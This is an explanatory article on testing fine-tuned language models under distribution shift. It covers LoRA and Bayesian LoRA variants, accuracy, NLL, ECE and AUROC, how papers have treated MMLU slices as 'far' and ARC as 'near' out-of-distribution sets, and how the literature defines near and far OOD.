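# Testing fine-tuned language models on shifted benchmarks: MMLU subject slices and the meaning of near and far out-of-distribution

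## Fine-tuning, multiple-choice benchmarks and the scores used

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A developer first trains the model on a very large body of general text, a stage called pretraining. Researchers then often fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset for a single task, such as answering school science questions. This smaller dataset is called the fine-tuning set, or source.

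A fine-tuned model usually does well on unseen questions from its fine-tuning dataset. To test it more broadly, researchers score it on other datasets, called targets. A target is out-of-distribution (OOD) when its questions come from a different distribution than some reference, usually the fine-tuning set. Many researchers sort targets into near and far OOD. A few subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, are a common choice for far targets. A subject or group of subjects with its own score is called a slice.

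These labels matter because readers take steady results on a far slice as evidence that a method will work on unfamiliar material. The strength of that evidence depends on how the researcher picked the slice, how hard its questions are and what the pretraining text already contained.

### Fine-tuning with LoRA

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers arranged in large matrices. Pretraining adjusts the weights to give a high probability to each token that actually comes next in the text. Fine-tuning does the same for the answers in pairs of a prompt x and an answer y, raising the sum of log P(y_t | x, y_<t) over the answer's tokens. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, so each new task produces another complete copy of the model. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, each copy has 175 billion weights.

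Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix W₀, which turns an input vector a into an output h = W₀·a. LoRA keeps W₀ frozen and adds a trainable correction:

h = W₀·a + B·A·a

The matrix A reduces the input to a small number of values, r, called the rank, and B expands them back to full size. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the correction is zero and the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. If r = 8 and W₀ is a square matrix of side 4,096, A and B together hold 65,536 numbers, while W₀ holds 16.8 million. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) applied LoRA at that rank to Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion weights, and trained about 6 million numbers in all.

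Although the correction is small, Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning on the models they tried. It also leaves the pretrained model intact, so researchers can remove B·A to restore the original and test the model on the same questions with and without fine-tuning.

### Answering with a letter

To put a multiple-choice question to a model, the researcher writes the question and its lettered options into a prompt that ends with "Answer:". The model then gives a raw score z, a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. The researcher keeps only the scores for A, B, C and D and rescales them so that they add up to one:

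p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)]

Suppose the model gives the four answer letters probabilities of 0.06, 0.42, 0.09 and 0.03, with the other 0.40 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Rescaled to sum to 1, the four probabilities become 0.10, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05, so the model predicts B with a confidence of 0.70. This confidence doesn't reflect the 0.40 that the model placed on other tokens.

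Fine-tuning for multiple-choice tests raises the probability of the correct letter, so it trains both the subject matter and the habit of replying with a letter. That habit can affect scores on other benchmarks. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B, a small open-weight model, to match the distribution of human replies in two datasets, then tested it on MMLU. After tuning on opinion polls with lettered options, the model got fewer questions right in almost all of 15 randomly chosen MMLU topics. After tuning on short free-text replies from the game show Family Feud, it got more right. Jo suspects that training on letters for opinion questions interferes with how the model uses letters in other tasks, but calls this explanation inconclusive. Even so, a change in an MMLU score may come partly from the answer format as well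 as the subject.

### OpenBookQA, ARC and MMLU

OpenBookQA is often used for fine-tuning. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset, which is based on 1,326 elementary science facts. For each question, a crowd worker took one of these facts, combined it with an everyday fact of their own, and wrote a question with four options. A question was kept only if two simple programs, one using text search and the other word association, got it wrong and at least four of five other workers got it right. This left 5,957 questions, of which 4,957 are for training. People answer about 92% of the questions correctly.

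Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, built ARC from 7,787 science questions in real school tests for grades 3 to 9, roughly ages 8 to 13. They put a question in the Challenge set if two simple programs, one using text search and the other word co-occurrence, both got it wrong, and in the Easy set otherwise. The names indicate little about school level, since eighth-grade questions make up about 41% of each set. OpenBookQA's workers had to write questions that a similar pair of programs got wrong, so in that respect OpenBookQA is more like ARC-Challenge than ARC-Easy.

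MMLU includes much more advanced questions. Its 57 subjects run from elementary mathematics to professional law, each with at least 100 test questions. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had students collect the 15,908 four-option questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess.

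| Dataset | Training / development / test questions | A question in its style | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 / 500 / 500 | Which lets the most heat through: new jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a cotton hat? | The steel spoon |
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 / 570 / 2,376 | What does a barometer tell you about the air: its speed, pressure, humidity or temperature? | Pressure |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 / 299 / 1,172 | Which property of a mineral can you judge by eye: luster, mass, weight or hardness? | Luster |
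| MMLU, all subjects | none / 1,540, plus 5 examples per subject / 14,079 | College physics: two Nichrome wires meet end to end. One is twice as long, the other twice as thick in cross-section. Their free ends are at 8.0 and 1.0 volts. What is the voltage at the join: 2.4, 3.3, 4.5 or 5.7? | 2.4 volts |

The spoon question needs one school fact and the knowledge that steel is a metal. In the physics question, the longer wire has four times the resistance of the shorter one, so it accounts for four fifths of the 7-volt drop and the potential at the join is 2.4 volts. Moving from OpenBookQA to this slice changes the topic, the level and the kind of reasoning at once.

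MMLU deliberately has no training set. Hendrycks and colleagues designed it to measure what a model had learned in pretraining, and they assumed that the model had already encountered the relevant knowledge on the internet. Researchers who use an MMLU subject as unfamiliar material are therefore testing models on topics that Hendrycks and colleagues expected pretraining to have covered.

### Four scores

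In-distribution testing scores a fine-tuned model on held-out questions from the same dataset as its fine-tuning questions. Yang and colleagues, for instance, trained on OpenBookQA's training questions and tested on its development questions. In-distribution and shifted tests use the same scores, except for AUROC, which compares the two kinds of input.

**Accuracy** is the share of questions for which the model's top letter is correct. Random guessing among four options gives 25% on average. On a slice of n questions with accuracy p, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), which is five percentage points when n = 100 and p = 0.5, so a gap of two or three points between methods on one small subject can easily be due to chance.

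**Negative log-likelihood (NLL)** looks at the probability that the model gave to the correct option:

NLL = −(1/N) · Σ log p(correct option)

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) is better. A correct option given probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, one given 0.25 adds 1.39, and one given 0.01 adds 4.61, so a few confident mistakes can raise the average sharply. This happened when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ARC-Challenge with ordinary LoRA. After 5,000 training steps, the model answered 66.3% of the test questions correctly, but its NLL was 3.28, worse than the 1.39 it would have scored by giving every option a probability of one quarter.

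**Expected calibration error (ECE)** compares confidence with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. To compute ECE, the researcher sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

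Here are ten made-up answers in two bins:

| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or below | 0.30, 0.40, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.40 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.28, which most papers would print as 28. Over all ten answers, average confidence is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.50, a difference of only 0.20. ECE is larger because it adds the slight underconfidence in the lower bin to the overconfidence in the upper bin, whereas the two partly cancel in the overall averages.

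A model with a low ECE is not necessarily useful. One that gives 25% to every option and is right a quarter of the time has an ECE of zero, so ECE should be reported with accuracy or NLL. ECE is also noisy on small slices. *BaRA* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a variant of LoRA, used 15 bins and MMLU slices of about 100 questions. That leaves fewer than seven answers per bin on average, so accuracy and confidence will differ in most bins by chance alone.

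**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. The researcher gives each input a score that should be higher for unfamiliar material, such as one minus the model's confidence. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting as half. If three in-distribution questions score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD questions score 0.3 and 0.6, the OOD question scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. AUROC does not measure whether the model answered the questions correctly.

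Researchers test models on shifted data because a deployed model receives inputs unlike those in its fine-tuning set. They measure confidence as well as accuracy because fine-tuned models tend to be overconfident, especially after training on small datasets.

It is harder to say how much of the overconfidence on a shifted target comes from fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues take large pretrained models to be reasonably well calibrated, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's average confidence differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points on some MMLU subjects, with no fine-tuning and no worked examples in the prompt. With a few worked examples, the largest gap was still 14 points. Newer models may be better calibrated than GPT-3, but a poor ECE on an MMLU slice shows damage from fine-tuning only if the same model had a better ECE on that slice before fine-tuning.

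### MMLU in 2026

The largest GPT-3 model averaged 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. Frontier models now score close to the maximum, and part of the remaining gap is due to errors in the benchmark's answer key. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes MMLU as the dominant general benchmark through 2023, but reports that it stopped distinguishing the leading models once they consistently passed 90%. Some developers no longer report MMLU scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists none for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though it notes that developers may also omit a benchmark because of cost or positioning.

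Smaller open-weight models still have plenty of room to improve on these benchmarks, and researchers who study fine-tuning mostly work with those models. Jo's experiments and those of Duan and colleagues both date from 2026. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on OpenBookQA, then tested it on ARC as a small shift and on MMLU chemistry and physics as a large one. With ordinary LoRA, accuracy was 92.3% on OpenBookQA and 53.0% on each of the two MMLU subjects, while ECE rose from 6.4 to about 23. These figures are averages over three training runs, and the reported spread covers variation between runs but not the sampling error from having only a hundred or so questions in each slice.

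## How MMLU subjects came to stand for a large distribution shift

Duan and colleagues tested their model on ARC as a small shift and on two MMLU subjects as a large one, following a design that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023. Yang and colleagues wanted to find out whether Laplace-LoRA, their method for reducing overconfidence, still worked on questions unlike the fine-tuning set. Later papers on the same problem kept most of the design, but some chose other MMLU subjects for the large shift. Some also reused earlier results.

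### The 2023 experiment

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA with LoRA. After 5,000 training steps, they scored the model on six other sets without training it further. They called ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge a "smaller distribution shift" because both contain common-sense multiple-choice questions similar to those in OpenBookQA. For the "larger distribution shift" they picked four groups of MMLU subjects, using the grouping of Hendrycks and colleagues:

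| Group | MMLU subjects |
|---|---|
| Computer science | College computer science, high school computer science, computer security, machine learning |
| Engineering | Electrical engineering |
| Law | Professional law, international law, jurisprudence |
| Health | College medicine, professional medicine, clinical knowledge, anatomy, virology, nutrition, human aging |

Together these four groups make up 15 of the 57 subjects. The engineering group contains only electrical engineering, so its results apply only to that subject. Yang and colleagues gave no reason for choosing these groups or for calling them a larger shift.

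Standard fine-tuning ends with one set of LoRA weights, θ*. Many slightly different weights would fit the training questions almost as well, and they could disagree about other questions. Laplace-LoRA uses that possible disagreement to lower the model's confidence. Once training is over, the method treats the weights as draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on θ*:

θ ~ N(θ*, Σ), with Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

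The Fisher information matrix F measures how tightly the training questions constrain the weights. The number λ sets the strength of a prior that pulls the weights towards zero. Yang and colleagues tuned λ using only the training questions. The full F would have a row and a column for each of the roughly 6 million LoRA weights, so they approximated it layer by layer.

For a new question x, they treated the logits z as a linear function of the weights near θ*, which makes the logits Gaussian too:

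z(x) ~ N(z*(x), J·Σ·Jᵀ)

Here z*(x) are the logits of the ordinary fine-tuned model, and J contains their derivatives with respect to the weights. They then drew many sets of logits, converted each set to probabilities and averaged the results. Suppose the top option's logit is 3 higher than that of the only other plausible option, which gives a confidence of 0.95. If that difference has a standard deviation of 3, the averaged confidence is about 0.8. The top answer usually stays the same, so the method changes confidence much more than accuracy.

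| Test set | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, Laplace | ECE, standard | ECE, Laplace | NLL, standard | NLL, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 78.7 | 78.9 | 16.1 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9 | 69.2 | 22.2 | 8.8 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7 | 78.5 | 15.8 | 6.2 | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| Computer science | 42.0 | 45.1 | 34.2 | 15.8 | 1.90 | 1.35 |
| Engineering | 41.2 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 25.5 | 2.19 | 1.58 |
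| Law | 37.4 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 24.7 | 2.12 | 1.74 |
| Health | 48.3 | 49.1 | 34.2 | 17.9 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

With standard fine-tuning, accuracy was 30 to 41 points lower on the MMLU groups than on OpenBookQA, and ECE more than doubled. The two ARC sets come from the same school tests, but accuracy fell by one point on ARC-Easy, with no loss of calibration, and by almost 11 points on ARC-Challenge.

Laplace-LoRA lowered ECE everywhere, by more than half on ARC and computer science but by only about a third on engineering and law. The model was still badly calibrated on MMLU. Uniform guessing gives an NLL of 1.39. Standard fine-tuning did worse than this on all four groups, and Laplace-LoRA did better only on computer science, and only slightly.

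The accuracy gain on computer science, from 42.0% to 45.1%, may be due to chance, since standard fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 3.2 points there. For Laplace-LoRA, the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.0 on all six shifted sets, which suggests a single run.

In a second version of the test, Yang and colleagues held back a fifth of the training questions for validation and used the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) with the best validation accuracy. For standard fine-tuning, accuracy on the MMLU groups changed by at most about three points. ECE fell much more, to 9.8 on OpenBookQA and to between 20.7 and 28.4 on MMLU. Engineering went from the worst ECE of the four groups to the best. A model's overconfidence on a far set therefore depends heavily on when training stops, and an ECE of 38 on engineering is weak evidence of how far engineering is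 from OpenBookQA.

### How the far set changed

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, kept the same model, source and near sets but replaced the four MMLU groups with two subjects, college chemistry and college physics. Their method, also called BLoB, learns how uncertain the weights are during fine-tuning, whereas Laplace-LoRA estimates this afterwards. Each entry of LoRA's matrix A has a mean, stored in M, and a standard deviation, stored in Ω, and training adjusts both:

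W = W₀ + B·(M + Ω ∘ E)

E is fresh random noise, and ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. A penalty term keeps the standard deviations from shrinking to zero. At test time, Wang and colleagues sampled the weights ten times and averaged the resulting probabilities. They described OpenBookQA as elementary-level science and the two MMLU subjects as college-level, but did not explain why they dropped the original groups.

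*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) kept chemistry and physics as test sets but used a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its method, ScalaBL, puts r random numbers between LoRA's two matrices, where r is the LoRA rank, and learns a mean and a variance for each. On this model, ScalaBL adds 912 trainable parameters to ordinary LoRA, while BLoB adds about 1.6 million. Duan and colleagues (2026) used the same model and test sets.

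*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) went back to Llama-2-7B and the original four groups. Its method makes both LoRA matrices random and generates each from a smaller random matrix.

| Paper | Source | Near set | Far set (MMLU) | Base model | Reason or description given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge | Computer science, engineering, law, health | Llama-2-7B | ARC questions are similar to the source; no reason for the far set |
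| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge | College chemistry, college physics | Llama-2-7B | ARC is also science; the far set is college-level |
| Samplawski and colleagues, 2025 | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge | College chemistry, college physics | Qwen2.5-7B, with Llama-2-7B in an appendix | ARC is also grade-school science; the far set is undergraduate-level and "more challenging" |
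| Duan and colleagues, 2026 | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge | College chemistry, college physics | Qwen2.5-7B | Small and large shift |
| Lin and colleagues, 2026 | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge | Computer science, engineering, law, health | Llama-2-7B | Settings follow Yang and colleagues |

The change of subjects affected what the far test could measure. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, every method scored between 28% and 33% on physics. With only about 100 questions, those scores are too close to the 25% expected from guessing to show that Llama-2-7B could do the task at all. Only Laplace-LoRA, at 1.36, had an NLL below 1.39, the value for giving all four options equal probability. When accuracy is this close to chance, a method can improve its NLL simply by spreading probability more evenly over the options.

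Qwen2.5-7B had a different problem at the near end, where ARC-Easy was easier for it than OpenBookQA, the dataset it was tuned on. After standard fine-tuning, it scored 95.6% on ARC-Easy and 92.3% on OpenBookQA, and its ECE was also lower on ARC-Easy, at 3.5 against 6.4. Samplawski and colleagues still called ARC a smaller distribution shift. On physics the model reached 53%, so the slice measured some real ability in Qwen2.5-7B, while Llama-2-7B's score had been close to guesswork.

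### Results carried over from earlier papers

These papers compare a new method with several older ones, called baselines. The comparison is fair only if all the methods ran under the same conditions, but some baseline figures come from earlier papers.

Samplawski and colleagues say in their appendix on Llama-2-7B that they copied Wang and colleagues' figures for Laplace-LoRA and for an older method, Bayes by Backprop. They reran the other methods, storing the frozen base weights in 16 bits where Wang and colleagues had used 8. BLoB's ECE on chemistry was 9.8 in the original paper and 15.4 in the rerun. Laplace-LoRA's copied figure stayed at 10.8, so BLoB went from better calibrated than Laplace-LoRA on chemistry to worse. The rerun BLoB figure has a standard deviation of 3.4, so chance may explain part of the change.

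The two papers differ even more for an ensemble of three fine-tuned models, whose ECE on ARC-Challenge was 7.6 in the original and 19.1 in the rerun.

Lin and colleagues write that all the methods they compared shared the same data splits and computing budget. Yet dozens of their baseline figures match those of Yang and colleagues to the decimal, including the standard deviations, which new training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce. The matching figures also come from two checkpoints. For standard fine-tuning, the OpenBookQA results come from the checkpoint chosen by validation, while the results on shifted sets come from the 5,000-step checkpoint. ECE thus appears to jump from 9.8 on OpenBookQA to between 34 and 38 on MMLU. It actually rose from 9.8 to between 21 and 28 at the validation-chosen checkpoint, and from 16.1 to between 34 and 38 at the 5,000-step checkpoint.

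The mixture affects one of the paper's main findings. Lin and colleagues report that Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest ECE on three of the four MMLU groups: computer science, law and health. One of its competitors was a cheaper version of Laplace-LoRA that treats only the LoRA weights in the model's last layer as uncertain. For this version, their table combines ECE on the shifted sets from the 5,000-step checkpoint with NLL from the validation-chosen one. Yang and colleagues had published the ECE for both:

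| MMLU group | Last-layer Laplace, 5,000 steps (used by Lin and colleagues) | Last-layer Laplace, validation-chosen checkpoint | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 30.3 | 12.6 | 11.1 |
| Engineering | 39.7 | 12.6 | 20.4 |
| Law | 33.6 | 15.7 | 16.5 |
| Health | 33.5 | 15.3 | 12.9 |

With the figures from the validation-chosen checkpoint, Bayesian-LoRA leads on two groups instead of three and is well behind on engineering. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which teaches a model to put slightly less than full probability on the correct answer. Yang and colleagues do not mention it, so label smoothing may account for some of the remaining difference.

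Lin and colleagues argue that their method does better on MMLU because a correction made after training is a fixed rescaling, which no longer fits when the data change a lot. This is true of temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, but not of Laplace-LoRA, whose correction depends on J and so differs from question to question.

The ordinary LoRA results of Duan and colleagues may be another case. After rounding, their accuracy and ECE on OpenBookQA and the two MMLU subjects match those of Samplawski and colleagues. One paper averaged three runs and the other eight, so it would be surprising if all these figures matched by chance.

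Even within one table, the methods may have been tested on different questions. Samplawski and colleagues report an accuracy of 54.69% for BLoB on chemistry, averaged over eight runs. With 100 questions per run, there would be 800 answers in total, and no whole number of correct answers out of 800 gives that percentage. But 420 out of 768 does, which would mean 96 questions per run. The 53.00% for ordinary LoRA fits 100 questions per run. The four missing questions could move BLoB's accuracy by about two points in either direction, which is more than its 1.7-point lead over ordinary LoRA.

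Some in-distribution figures are also wrong. In Yang and colleagues' shift table, the ensemble's OpenBookQA results repeat those for Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. Wang and colleagues report OpenBookQA results in two tables, and the ensemble's ECE and NLL in one match those of LoRA with weight decay in the other.

### Whether rankings on ARC hold on MMLU

A separate far set is most useful if it can change which method looks best. The table shows ECE from the two papers that used chemistry and physics, with each paper's lowest value in each column in bold.

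| Paper and model | Method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Standard LoRA | 22.20 | 16.47 | 21.72 | 29.60 |
| | Ensemble | 7.59 | 6.44 | 12.04 | 17.52 |
| | Laplace-LoRA | **5.84** | 8.51 | 10.76 | **13.91** |
| | BLoB | 9.55 | **5.48** | **9.77** | 18.29 |
| Samplawski and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Standard LoRA | 7.72 | 3.48 | 23.29 | 23.22 |
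| | Ensemble | 6.18 | 2.63 | 19.49 | 17.33 |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 4.75 | 1.99 | **14.31** | **11.94** |
| | BLoB | 4.46 | 2.35 | 16.21 | 16.93 |
| | ScalaBL | **4.41** | **1.92** | 16.94 | 16.29 |

Standard LoRA had the highest ECE in every column, so the ARC results were enough to show that the other methods reduce overconfidence, but they were a poor guide to which method reduces it most. On Llama-2-7B, Laplace-LoRA and BLoB each had the lowest ECE on one ARC set and one MMLU subject. The pattern is clearer for NLL, where BLoB came second on ARC-Challenge and first on ARC-Easy but fell behind both Laplace-LoRA and the ensemble on chemistry and physics. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a slight drop under the larger shift but still describe BLoB's performance on shifted data as superior.

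On Qwen2.5-7B, ScalaBL had the lowest ECE on both ARC sets, by less than a tenth of a point. Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE on both MMLU subjects, by about two and four points. It also had the lowest accuracy on both, 48.8% on chemistry and 50.7% on physics, compared with 53.0% for standard LoRA. The choice of method on the far test therefore depends on whether the reader cares more about calibration or accuracy.

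The clearest reversal is in Yang and colleagues' results at the validation-chosen checkpoint. Full Laplace-LoRA had a lower ECE than the last-layer version on both ARC sets, but a higher one on all four MMLU groups. The difference was large on law, where the full version had an ECE of 23.9 and the last-layer version 15.7. Both versions started from the same fine-tuning procedure and answered the same questions, so the comparison avoids the problems with copied results, although each figure again seems to come from one run.

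Some of the smaller reversals may be noise, since chemistry and physics have only about 100 questions each. Still, a researcher who tested only on ARC could easily have picked a method that was not the best on MMLU.

### The case for calling MMLU a larger shift

None of the four papers that describe a reason or a setting for the split between ARC and MMLU supports it with a measured distance. Their authors relied on their own judgment, and they considered different things.

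Yang and colleagues pointed out that ARC, like OpenBookQA, has multiple-choice questions that call for common sense. MMLU is also multiple-choice, and Samplawski and colleagues used the same prompt for it as for OpenBookQA. The answer format therefore cannot explain why MMLU is farther away, which leaves the topic and level of the questions.

Law is a reasonable choice for the far end by topic, because OpenBookQA is about elementary science. Chemistry and physics are much less obvious choices, since OpenBookQA has questions about topics such as which materials conduct heat, which a physics course covers in more depth. When Wang and colleagues replaced law and computer science with chemistry and physics, they arguably moved the far set closer to the source in topic. They describe the sets by level instead, with college questions at the far end and elementary ones at the near end. The original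 groups are uneven by that standard, since computer science includes both a high school and a college subject.

Level is also hard to separate from difficulty. Samplawski and colleagues call the MMLU subjects more challenging, but they would be more challenging even for a model that was not trained on OpenBookQA. A drop in accuracy on MMLU does not establish that the shift is large, because harder questions on familiar topics would also lower accuracy. The same model's score before fine-tuning would help distinguish the effect of shift from that of difficulty, but none of the shift tables in these four papers includes one.

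The near and far labels also depend on the fine-tuning set. If that set were medical, the health group would be the natural near set, and ARC might be farther away than several MMLU subjects. All five papers use OpenBookQA for fine-tuning, so their experiments don't test whether the order changes with a different fine-tuning set.

Most readers would probably agree that professional law is less like OpenBookQA than ARC is, but they couldn't rank law against engineering by eye, or tell whether college physics is farther from OpenBookQA than nutrition is. The questions in all these datasets are public, so the authors could have compared the texts directly.

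## What "near" and "far" have been taken to mean

The labels "near" and "far" are common in research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where a program spots unfamiliar inputs so that a model can decline to answer them. Much of this research uses image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Researchers have labeled a pair of datasets near or far based on the kind of shift between them, how easily a detector spots it, how often a classifier confuses the two, how alike a person judges them to be, and how much scores fall. These criteria often produce different labels for the same pair, and two of them don't work for multiple-choice questions.

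### Difference in distribution

The simplest definition of OOD doesn't separate near from far. *Explanation Shift* (2023) counts new data as OOD if its inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, that is, if P(X) ≠ P(X′). Almost any two datasets meet this condition, including ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which come from the same school tests. Adding a few questions about magnets to a copy of OpenBookQA would also be enough to make the original OOD relative to the copy.

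Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this definition, which they call difference-in-distribution. They warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They instead divide OOD data into transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Going by the names, a translated exam would be a transformed distribution, because each question is an altered version of an original. ARC would be a related distribution for a model that learned from OpenBookQA. Law would belong to the complement of school science, which is everything outside it, and program-generated test questions would be synthetic. A method could work well on translated questions and still fail on law, so a claim about "OOD data" should state the type, and Farquhar and Gal provide a template for doing so.

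Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, had already objected to the habit of treating any dataset other than the training set as OOD. They argued that the shifts that matter in practice are semantic, and that a shift counts as semantic only relative to a stated context, such as object recognition.

### Semantic and background shift in text

For text, Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, turned this idea into a formal definition. They split the features φ of an input x into a semantic part and a background part:

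φ(x) = [φ_s(x); φ_b(x)]

Background features are independent of the label y, and semantic features are not:

p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b), but p(φ_s | y) ≠ p(φ_s)

For a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative, "best" is a semantic feature because it is more common in positive reviews, while "movie" is a background feature because it is about equally common in both. Moving to book reviews is a background shift, a form of covariate shift, because "book" replaces "movie" but "best" remains. Semantic shift occurs when the test data contain classes absent from training, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

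Many real shifts combine both kinds, and Arora and colleagues classify each by the more prominent one. They also assume that the two sets of features are independent, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They exclude changes of task, since users usually know what a system is for.

### Near and far as kinds of shift

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022; a different team from Laplace-LoRA's) uses a similar split to define near and far. In their benchmark for image classifiers, an input is OOD only if its true label is absent from the training data. Near-OOD datasets have only this semantic shift, while far-OOD datasets also have an obvious covariate shift.

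One of their training sets is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and trucks. The near sets are two other photo collections, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far sets include handwritten digits and textures. To keep the labels separate, they removed 1,207 TinyImageNet images that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes. When the training set is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their definition counts pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as near because the two datasets have a similar background style, though few people would say that clothing resembles digits.

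Mukhoti and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define near and far in much the same way, but also name the case in which only the style changes:

| | Same classes as in training | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Similar style | In distribution | Near-OOD |
| Different style | Shifted | Far-OOD |

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) defines "near" and "far" differently. In this paper, near-OOD inputs keep their labels but have slightly altered features, such as added noise. Far-OOD inputs are probably unrelated to the training data, like pictures of dogs in a dataset of digits. The paper writes the near condition as 0 < dist ≤ ε but doesn't specify the distance measure or the value of ε. A slightly pixelated photo of a cat is therefore near-OOD in this paper, but it would not be OOD under OpenOOD's definition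 if the training set contained cats.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) replaces the "near" and "far" labels with graded levels of semantic and covariate shift, set by distances between numerical representations of text and images. This preserves more information than a single label, because an input can have a high level of one shift and a low level of the other.

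### Near as hard to detect

Another definition classes inputs as near-OOD if a detector easily mistakes them for in-distribution ones. In his university lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) describes near samples as close to the training set and difficult to detect, and far samples as very easy to detect. He credits this definition to OpenOOD, but OpenOOD defines the labels by kind of shift. His table of examples, also based on OpenOOD, lists Fashion-MNIST as far from MNIST, while OpenOOD lists it as near.

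Detectability depends on the detector as well as the data. Arora and colleagues compared two detectors. The first used GPT-2, a small language model that they trained on the source texts, and flagged inputs with high perplexity, meaning text that the model predicted poorly. The second used RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned as a classifier, and flagged inputs that it classified with low confidence. The table gives AUROC as a percentage and the change in the classifier's accuracy between source and target.

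| Source → target | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) → Yelp (business reviews) | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| Yelp → SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
| SNLI → RTE (both ask whether one sentence follows from another) | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
| RTE → SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | +6.9 |

The move from SST-2 to Yelp would count as far by the perplexity detector and near by the confidence detector. Arora and colleagues explain that a well-calibrated classifier that still answers correctly on the new data also stays confident, so its confidence gives little sign of a shift.

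For new classes, the detectors ranked in the opposite order. When the source was the five most common categories in a news dataset and the target was the other 36, confidence had an AUROC of 78.9 and perplexity only 60.2. On a set of sentence pairs built around antonyms, perplexity's AUROC was 4.5, well below chance, meaning that GPT-2 almost always assigned lower perplexity to the OOD pairs than to the source pairs. Arora and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since the two sentences in each pair shared most of their words.

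### Confusion log probability

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call OOD data near when it is "meaningfully similar" to the training data and far when it is unrelated. In a system for diagnosing disease, a patient with an unusual combination of conditions would be near, and the output of a broken sensor would be far. Winkens and colleagues expect near cases to be more common in practice.

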